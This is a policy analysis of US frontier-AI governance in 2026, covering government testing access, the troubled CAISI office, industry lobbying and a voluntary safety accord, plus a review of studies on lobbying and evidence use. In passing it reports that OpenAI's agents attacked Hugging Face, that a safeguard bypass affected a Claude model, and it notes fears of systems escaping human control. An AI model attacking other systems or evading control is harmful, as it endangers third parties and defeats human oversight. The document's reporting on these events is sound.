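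Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a developer gives a model to other "trusted partners", not necessarily before it releases the model to everyone. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the system, and on 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to settle it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting framework, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

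The order forbade officials from using it to make licensing compulsory, but the Commerce Department had other powers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The model was offline by that Friday because the department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, wrote that the apparent causes were a method of bypassing the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's contact in the government was Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing.

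Personal relations made the dispute worse. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official complained of Anthropic's "inability to communicate effectively", while a source close to the company said Anthropic had not refused to fix the problem. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Ball had warned in May that, without an agreed procedure, the government would deal with companies in an "opaque and essentially lawless" way. The June order provided a procedure, but it was not ready in time and did not govern export controls.

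### CAISI without a permanent director

The Commerce Department already had an office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration decided to emphasise innovation over safety. Companies voluntarily give it models to test, as they do with Britain's AI Security Institute.

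In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. He was out after four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Unnamed sources in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gave a slightly different account, saying that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Officially, the department thanked him and said it had chosen another direction.

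His replacement, Chris Fall, had been a senior science official at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. Fall led talks with Anthropic in June about restoring access to its models, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held the post in November.

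CAISI had also stopped publishing. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the office because of national security concerns. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open results helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models helped businesses avoid them. He accepted that the NSA had expertise CAISI lacked and that adversaries might steal the technology.

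There is a good case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank's network would help criminals as well as the bank. But this does not justify withholding every finding. CAISI could publish a model's overall score or describe its own test methods without giving instructions for an attack.

Officials also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

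By November the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. The centre receives $10 million a year.

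A testing office with no powers depends on political backing for almost everything. Companies have less reason to spend time with its staff if they think a minister will ignore the results, or if they can complain directly to that minister, as Amazon did. Specialists who could earn far more in industry have less reason to join after the last two directors lasted four days and three months. If the office does not publish its results, it loses its main way of reaching Congress and the public when the White House will not listen.

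Some people think closeness to the White House could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some support from Britain, where staff of the AI Security Institute can reach the prime minister directly. CAISSI had no comparable route to Trump while it was one part of a department with many other responsibilities.

Political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrasses a company or the president. Andy Burnham's government published the institute's letter warning him about AI, so anyone could compare it with what he told MPs. CAISSI's informal reporting line gives it no such protection. A closer relationship with the White House would probably be worthwhile if the centre could publish again and had a permanent director who could object to interference. Without those, the White House would get better advice, but outsiders could no longer tell whether officials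 acted on it.

### An industry-funded regulator

After the government let Anthropic's models back on the market in early July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an independent body to oversee frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which sets and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. The AI body would have set standards and tried to prevent harm. Hassabis pitched it to White House officials, and many executives supported it.

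According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Trump in separate conversations that they were concerned about who would run the proposed body and whether it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it.

Their objection was serious. If the three leading developers supplied most of a regulator's money and experts, they could write standards that suited themselves and burdened smaller rivals. Rules on membership and funding might have reduced the problem, but Trump's refusal ended the discussion before officials could publish any. Three competitors could each reach the president, so none needed to negotiate those rules with Hassabis.

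The evidence of influence is weaker here than in May. There is no leaked order to compare with a later one, and Trump might have rejected a new regulator even if nobody had called him. However, White House officials told executives that consensus was hard to build when companies disagreed and their CEOs contacted Trump directly.

### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask the government to stop AI research immediately.

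The employees knew the technology well, and some had access to models that the public did not. But a letter did not give them a role in drafting an order or advance notice of Trump's next decision. Its request also required cooperation from other governments, so the White House could put it off more easily than a request for a domestic test.

Events that month strengthened their argument. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which increased officials' fears of models escaping control. Wiles, Bessent and others were meeting almost daily to discuss AI risks, including biological weapons and attacks on water and power supplies. These meetings had begun after the dispute in May, and the Journal's sources did not mention the letter as a reason for them.

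In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause before "superhuman" systems could escape human control. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slowdown, according to AP. Some critics suspected them of courting investors and of preparing for midterm elections at a time when many voters opposed data centres.

Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, writing that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Hours later, Huang took a call from Trump while on stage with Sacks at an event for a technology podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang put Trump on speaker, and Trump repeated to the audience that AI would not take over.

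### The accord of 29 September

The idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch with technology executives on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Politico confirmed this account with five unnamed people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

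Zuckerberg had access to Trump and timed his approach well, knowing that the president was about to host the companies and would want something to announce. A one-page text that most of the industry could accept was much easier to sign than a new law. It also reduced the room for proposals Zuckerberg liked less, such as a regulator.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The accord is 308 words long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

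- Companies monitor their models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

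The companies also promised to meet regularly to improve their standards and accepted that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The table compares the main requests with what followed.

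| Request | Who made it | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government access up to 90 days early | Drafters of the May order | Voluntary access up to 30 days early |
| Compulsory government testing | Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Not adopted |
| An industry-funded regulator | Hassabis, with support from many executives | Companies meet to discuss standards |
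| International work on tools for pacing AI development | More than 1,100 AI company employees | Not in the accord |
| A slowdown in frontier development | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Not in the accord; Trump publicly opposed it |

The accord's provision for outside auditing came closest to what safety researchers wanted, but the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AP that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

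The following Sunday, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The four leaders, none of whom is an AI researcher, report to Trump and Wiles.

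On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the accord's first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then.

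These deadlines make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was difficult in September. They come with no quality standard for auditors' work and no stated consequence for a company that misses a date. The companies would still be free to release a model that an auditor considered unsafe.

### Former officials at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies also hire people who know how the government makes these decisions. Tarun Chhabra, one of the White House officials who pushed for the 2022 chip controls, went to Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who wrote a Lawfare article criticising the collapse of the May order, has since joined Anthropic, according to his Lawfare biography. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June.

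Former officials know things that an outsider could take years to learn. Someone who worked in the White House can guess which departments will object to a draft, how long they will take, and which staff member can settle a disagreement. Someone who ran a testing office knows what evidence it needs and where it is short-staffed. Nakasone knows how the NSA handles secret assessments, and that knowledge became much more useful to an AI company when Trump put the agency in charge of classifying models. Federal rules temporarily restrict former senior officials from lobbying their old departments, but usually let them advise colleagues on what to say.

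Knowledge of government procedure loses value when the people in power change. Officials who served Biden may understand the process but have few friends in Trump's White House. Anthropic's hires did not prevent the June restrictions, and personal dislike seems to have mattered more than misunderstanding of procedure. Huang and Zuckerberg could speak to the president, so they did not need a former official to explain the process.

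Moving from an AI company into government is harder in Washington than in London. Britain's institute hires people from the companies it tests, while Burns reportedly lost his post at CAISSI because he had worked for Anthropic. The conflict of interest would be smaller if a new director had to sell any shares in a former employer and stay out of decisions about it, but a CAISSI director who came from Anthropic could hardly stay out of every decision about the company.

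### What independent researchers changed

Company heads influenced the White House more than independent researchers did in 2026. Some of the president's aides were learning about AI on the job and asked people in the industry how it worked. Independent researchers could have answered many of those questions, and CAISI existed partly for that purpose, but there is no public account of a named independent researcher changing the May draft, the June order or the accord.

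Frazier and Ball are the most likely to have influenced the text, because officials adopted an idea like theirs. They are still a weak example of AI safety researchers' influence, since the government was already testing models before release and both men work on law and policy rather than technical AI safety.

Researchers inside the companies may have had more influence. The engineer who resigned in September helped make the possibility of losing control of AI central to public debate, and two chief executives soon made a similar case. That debate probably contributed to Trump's decision to host the lunch, although the Hugging Face attack and other incidents had already increased the pressure. The employees did not control the outcome, and Zuckerberg, who opposed tighter rules, wrote the first draft of the accord.

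Speaking publicly can also put researchers' jobs at risk. In October three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who saw the dispute may be less willing to tell officials what they know.

The auditing requirement gives independent researchers their best opportunity so far. Six companies must each hire an outside evaluator by the end of December, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already bringing in evaluators. An evaluator could see problems that a company would not publish and report them to the company's board. However, the company chooses and pays the evaluator, and the accord does not require the findings to go to CAISSI.

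## What experiments and lobbying records show about access

The AI cases have no comparison groups to show what the White House would have decided in 2026 without David Sacks's phone call, or what the 2023 executive order would have contained without RAND's drafts. Researchers in other policy fields have run studies with comparison groups, though most of the subjects were less contentious than AI. Some assigned briefings at random, and others used events such as a senator's departure, which can suddenly change a lobbyist's contacts.

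### Who gets the meeting

In the summer of 2013, two graduate students, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, ran an experiment with the liberal group CREDO Action, which was seeking congressional co-sponsors for a bill banning certain chemicals. CREDO emailed 191 congressional offices and asked each to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents.

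Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, found that senior people were available three to four times as often when visitors were described as donors. According to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices offered ordinary constituents the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% for donors. Both percentages represent a handful of offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But the two versions of the email were randomly assigned, so sympathetic offices were as likely to get one as the other, and the difference can't be explained by officials meeting people they already agree with.

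The experiment involved one group and one bill, and it measured who came to the meeting, not what the office did afterwards. It may also understate the access large donors get. Kalla and Broockman note in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that the donors in the experiment were ordinary ones whom the offices did not already know.

In a later experiment, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a city has a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a chief of staff can choose which visitors to see.

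Most AI safety organisations have little to donate, and RAND's researchers gained access because officials needed help with a draft. Donors who get a meeting also don't always get the decision they want. Trump cancelled the May 2026 order even though OpenAI, whose president was a major donor, reportedly supported it.

### What contacts are worth

American lobbyists must report their clients and fees, so researchers can see how a lobbyist's revenue changes when the lobbyist loses a contact. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked in Congress. When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of that senator's former staff fell by 24%. The average loss was $177,000, according to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*. Revenue fell immediately and had not recovered several years later.

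The sudden drop suggests that clients had been paying for contact with the senator, because a lobbyist who understands tax law still understands it the day after the senator retires. The drop was also larger when the departing politician had sat on a powerful committee, such as those that control taxes and spending.

Clients may have paid for the contact because a former aide can get their argument heard and may also learn from old colleagues when a bill is about to advance. The study cannot separate these two benefits, or show that either changed a law, since clients may overestimate what they are buying. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing their connection to one senator.

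Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared contacts with expertise more directly. They used lobbying reports filed with the Senate, and treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns. When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists tended to follow the ones they were connected to onto the new subject. For example, if a senator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, a connected lobbyist who had worked on health would tend to start lobbying on defence, whereas one who relied on expertise would be expected to stay with health.

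Lobbyists with many connections also earned a steadier premium than specialists did. However, Bertrand and colleagues found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposite party listened to. That is encouraging for AI safety researchers, who have more expertise than contacts and lose some of their contacts whenever a government changes. As with the study of former Senate staff, though, fees reflect what clients value and don't show whether the lobbyist changed what legislators did.

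### When research reaches a decision

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a better test of whether information can change policy, conducted with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, the researchers offered mayors the results of evaluations of public programmes. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with large samples more than those with small ones, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or poor country.

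In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that cheap reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. Few studies of advice manage to measure a change in what governments do. But this policy was simple, and a mayor could adopt it with little opposition. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) warns that in ordinary politics many people with an interest in the outcome press selective evidence on the same mayor.

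Members of Congress are harder to study because most of what they propose never becomes law. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration asks congressional offices what they are already working on, such as the opioid crisis, then finds researchers who study the subject and arranges meetings and follow-up. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly chose which offices received this help on issues affecting children and families.

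The offices that got help introduced 23% more bills referring to research evidence, according to Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024). Two of the investigators reported in Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that these offices also came to value research 7% more for understanding problems. A parallel trial with more than 200 researchers found that the researchers benefited too.

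This experiment is the closest to what CeSIA and RAND do, and it supports the habit of starting with the official's own problem. But its main outcome was the language of bills, not their effects, and a legislator can cite a study to support a policy chosen for other reasons. The researchers also weren't campaigning for anything, and Penn State stressed that the programme provides evidence, not opinions, and does not lobby. An office might have less trust in a visitor who has come to argue for a licensing system.

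Governments often ignore good evidence, even when they helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up on 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. The trials ran from 2015 to 2019 in 67 departments. Each department had helped test an idea on its own residents, so it did not need persuading that the research applied locally.

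The cities later used the tested idea in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence hardly mattered. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that they adopted ideas with a negative measured effect about as often, 25% of the time. It mattered more whether the trial had changed a letter the city already sent. Cities kept the new version in about two-thirds of those cases, but in only about one in eight where the trial had needed a new letter.

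DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that inertia was the main reason for the difference. Staff reuse last year's letter, so an improvement to it survives, while someone has to remember to send a new letter and take responsibility for it. The yearly postage for a new letter is unlikely to explain the difference, because they found the same pattern for emails and other electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Both researchers and officials had predicted more adoption than there was.

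The cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing letters, so those trials may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, inertia is a plausible reason for advisers to prefer changing documents that governments already produce, because an office that must produce another version next year will probably start from the current one. CeSIA, for example, says it got a question about risk thresholds into a questionnaire that the OECD was already revising.

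### What one briefing might achieve

The Brazilian result gives a rough idea of how much difference a briefing can make. Suppose that 30 of every 100 mayors (an invented figure) would have sent reminder letters anyway. If the effect is 10 percentage points, briefing all 100 raises the number to 40. Ten briefings produce one extra adoption, and 30 of the 40 mayors who adopt the policy after a briefing would have adopted it without one.

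Organising the briefings takes more effort than that suggests, because some mayors will not come. If only four in ten attend, it takes 25 invitations to get one extra adoption.

Several people would usually have to agree to a decision about autonomous weapons or nuclear command. Suppose that three officials must all approve a stricter testing rule, that each has a 50% chance of doing so, and that they decide independently. The rule then has a 12.5% chance of being approved (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A briefing that raises one official's chance of approving it by 10 points, to 60%, raises the rule's chance by 2.5 points, to 15%. If briefings have the same effect on all three officials, the rule's chance rises to 21.6%.

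Even these figures apply only when nobody is arguing for the other side. A supplier with a contract at stake may brief the same officials the following day, and could cancel the effect. Safety researchers also have weaker evidence to offer, because nobody can run a trial of rules meant to prevent a rare catastrophe the way economists can test reminder letters on thousands of taxpayers. Some of the relevant facts are secret, so an official may reasonably suspect that an outside adviser doesn't know them.

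The effect could also be larger than in Brazil. An official who has a week to settle a technical clause and knows only one person who understands it may accept that person's wording. None of the experiments tested a situation like this, but RAND's work on the 2023 order may have been one. A change of 2.5 points in a major weapons decision could matter more than many tax letters. The Brazilian figure is therefore more useful for checking claims that most briefings succeed than for predicting whether a particular one will.

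### Why existing policy usually survives

Each experiment followed one attempt to inform or meet officials. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed whole disputes in Washington, across two Congresses between 1999 and 2002. Studies of lobbying often pick famous disputes, which tend to be the ones where something happened. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), the team avoided this by choosing lobbyists at random and asking each which issue they had most recently worked on, which produced 98 issues, including obscure ones.

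According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, about 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. The Cato Institute's review reports that the researchers tried several measures of resources, including campaign contributions and lobbying spending, and got similar results for individual groups and coalitions.

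Money may still influence policy. Wealthy interests won many of the earlier contests that shaped existing policy, and an industry that obtained a favourable tax rule 20 years ago only has to stop Congress from changing it. Both sides of a dispute also tend to recruit allies with money, so their resources partly cancel out. Because the team found its issues through lobbyists, it could not observe problems that nobody had paid anyone to raise. The Cato Institute's review notes that the concerns of the poor were missing from the agenda.

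A few large organisations may also have more influence than one would expect from total spending. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the positions of an established top tier of groups affect what passes, even though the combined spending on each side does not.

Existing policy also has an advantage because legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time and a proposal has to get past everyone with the power to stop it. But when advocates in the study won, policy usually changed a great deal. A campaign can therefore look like a failure for years and then succeed all at once, so an evaluation after sixteen months, like the one of ControlAI, may come too early to show whether the campaign will work.

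In American AI policy, this bias mostly favours companies that want few rules, because Congress has passed almost no binding law on frontier models. But it also protects existing rules. A chipmaker that wants to repeal the 2022 export controls faces the same resistance that the people who proposed them once faced. The study's data come from Washington long before AI lobbying became large, and they include no estimate for executive orders, which a president can sign or cancel in a day.

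### AI lobbying in Washington

The most direct evidence on AI companies' influence comes from interviews with people who observe it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting (steering which problems officials consider) as a main channel of industry influence, thirteen named advocacy, and ten named the companies' effect on academic research. The experts worried mainly that the result would be weak regulation or none. Their views are informed, but interviews can only show what experts believe about influence, not how much it changed a decision.

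Lobbying records at least show how many people are trying to gain access. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbyists' disclosures to the House of Representatives. In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11%.

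That count includes anyone who reported the subject even once, so it does not mean that a quarter of Washington's lobbyists work mainly on AI. The tax software company Intuit, with 51 such lobbyists, ranked just below Meta. The search also missed filings that used vague terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres.

Tanglis and O'Grady counted 6,110 instances of a client hiring a lobbyist, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of them, or 82%. Universities, unions and advocacy groups of every kind accounted for the rest, so AI safety organisations were only a small part of that remainder. British ministers' diaries show a similar imbalance in meetings.

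Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The newer companies account for much of the recent growth in lobbying spending. Anthropic's spending rose from $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) to $2.11 million in the third, and OpenAI's rose from $1 million to $1.53 million. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter. Meta spent more than any of them, but its spending grew only from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying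 heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

The three third-quarter filings add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two do not. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not explain why the total is higher than the sum of their filings. Both sets of figures show a record quarter for each company.

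Safety groups spend much less on lobbying than Meta does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against overriding state AI laws, spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early January 2026, according to Legis1 (2026). That is about $400,000 a quarter, roughly a fifteenth of what Meta spends on lobbying across all issues.

Safety groups also hire for contacts, as companies do. One lobbyist for Americans for Responsible Innovation was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*. Another federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, covers "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", the annual defence bill, chip controls and money for the government's AI testing centre. All seven lobbyists it names had worked in Congress, two of them as members. If connections lose value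 when a politician leaves office, as the study of Senate staff found, safety groups will have to keep hiring lobbyists with new ones.

AI companies disagree with each other about regulation, so adding up their lobbying spending combines money spent for and against the same measure. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and has publicly supported tighter chip controls that Nvidia opposes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

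Nvidia's record shows that total lobbying spending is a poor predictor of results. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* noted that the company won approval to sell AI chips to China around the time the GAIN AI Act failed. Nvidia then spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The three chip measures in the next defence bill still survived, though the company may have spent more because it expected to lose.

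The filings also leave out much of the influence described in the AI cases. Draca, who helped write the study of Senate staff, has since examined lobbyists who do not register and may be avoiding the reporting rules. Even if every lobbyist complied, the filings would not include a RAND researcher's draft, a Horizon fellow's memo or an official's conversation with a former colleague. Quarterly spending figures also cannot show which of Jensen Huang's calls with the president mattered.
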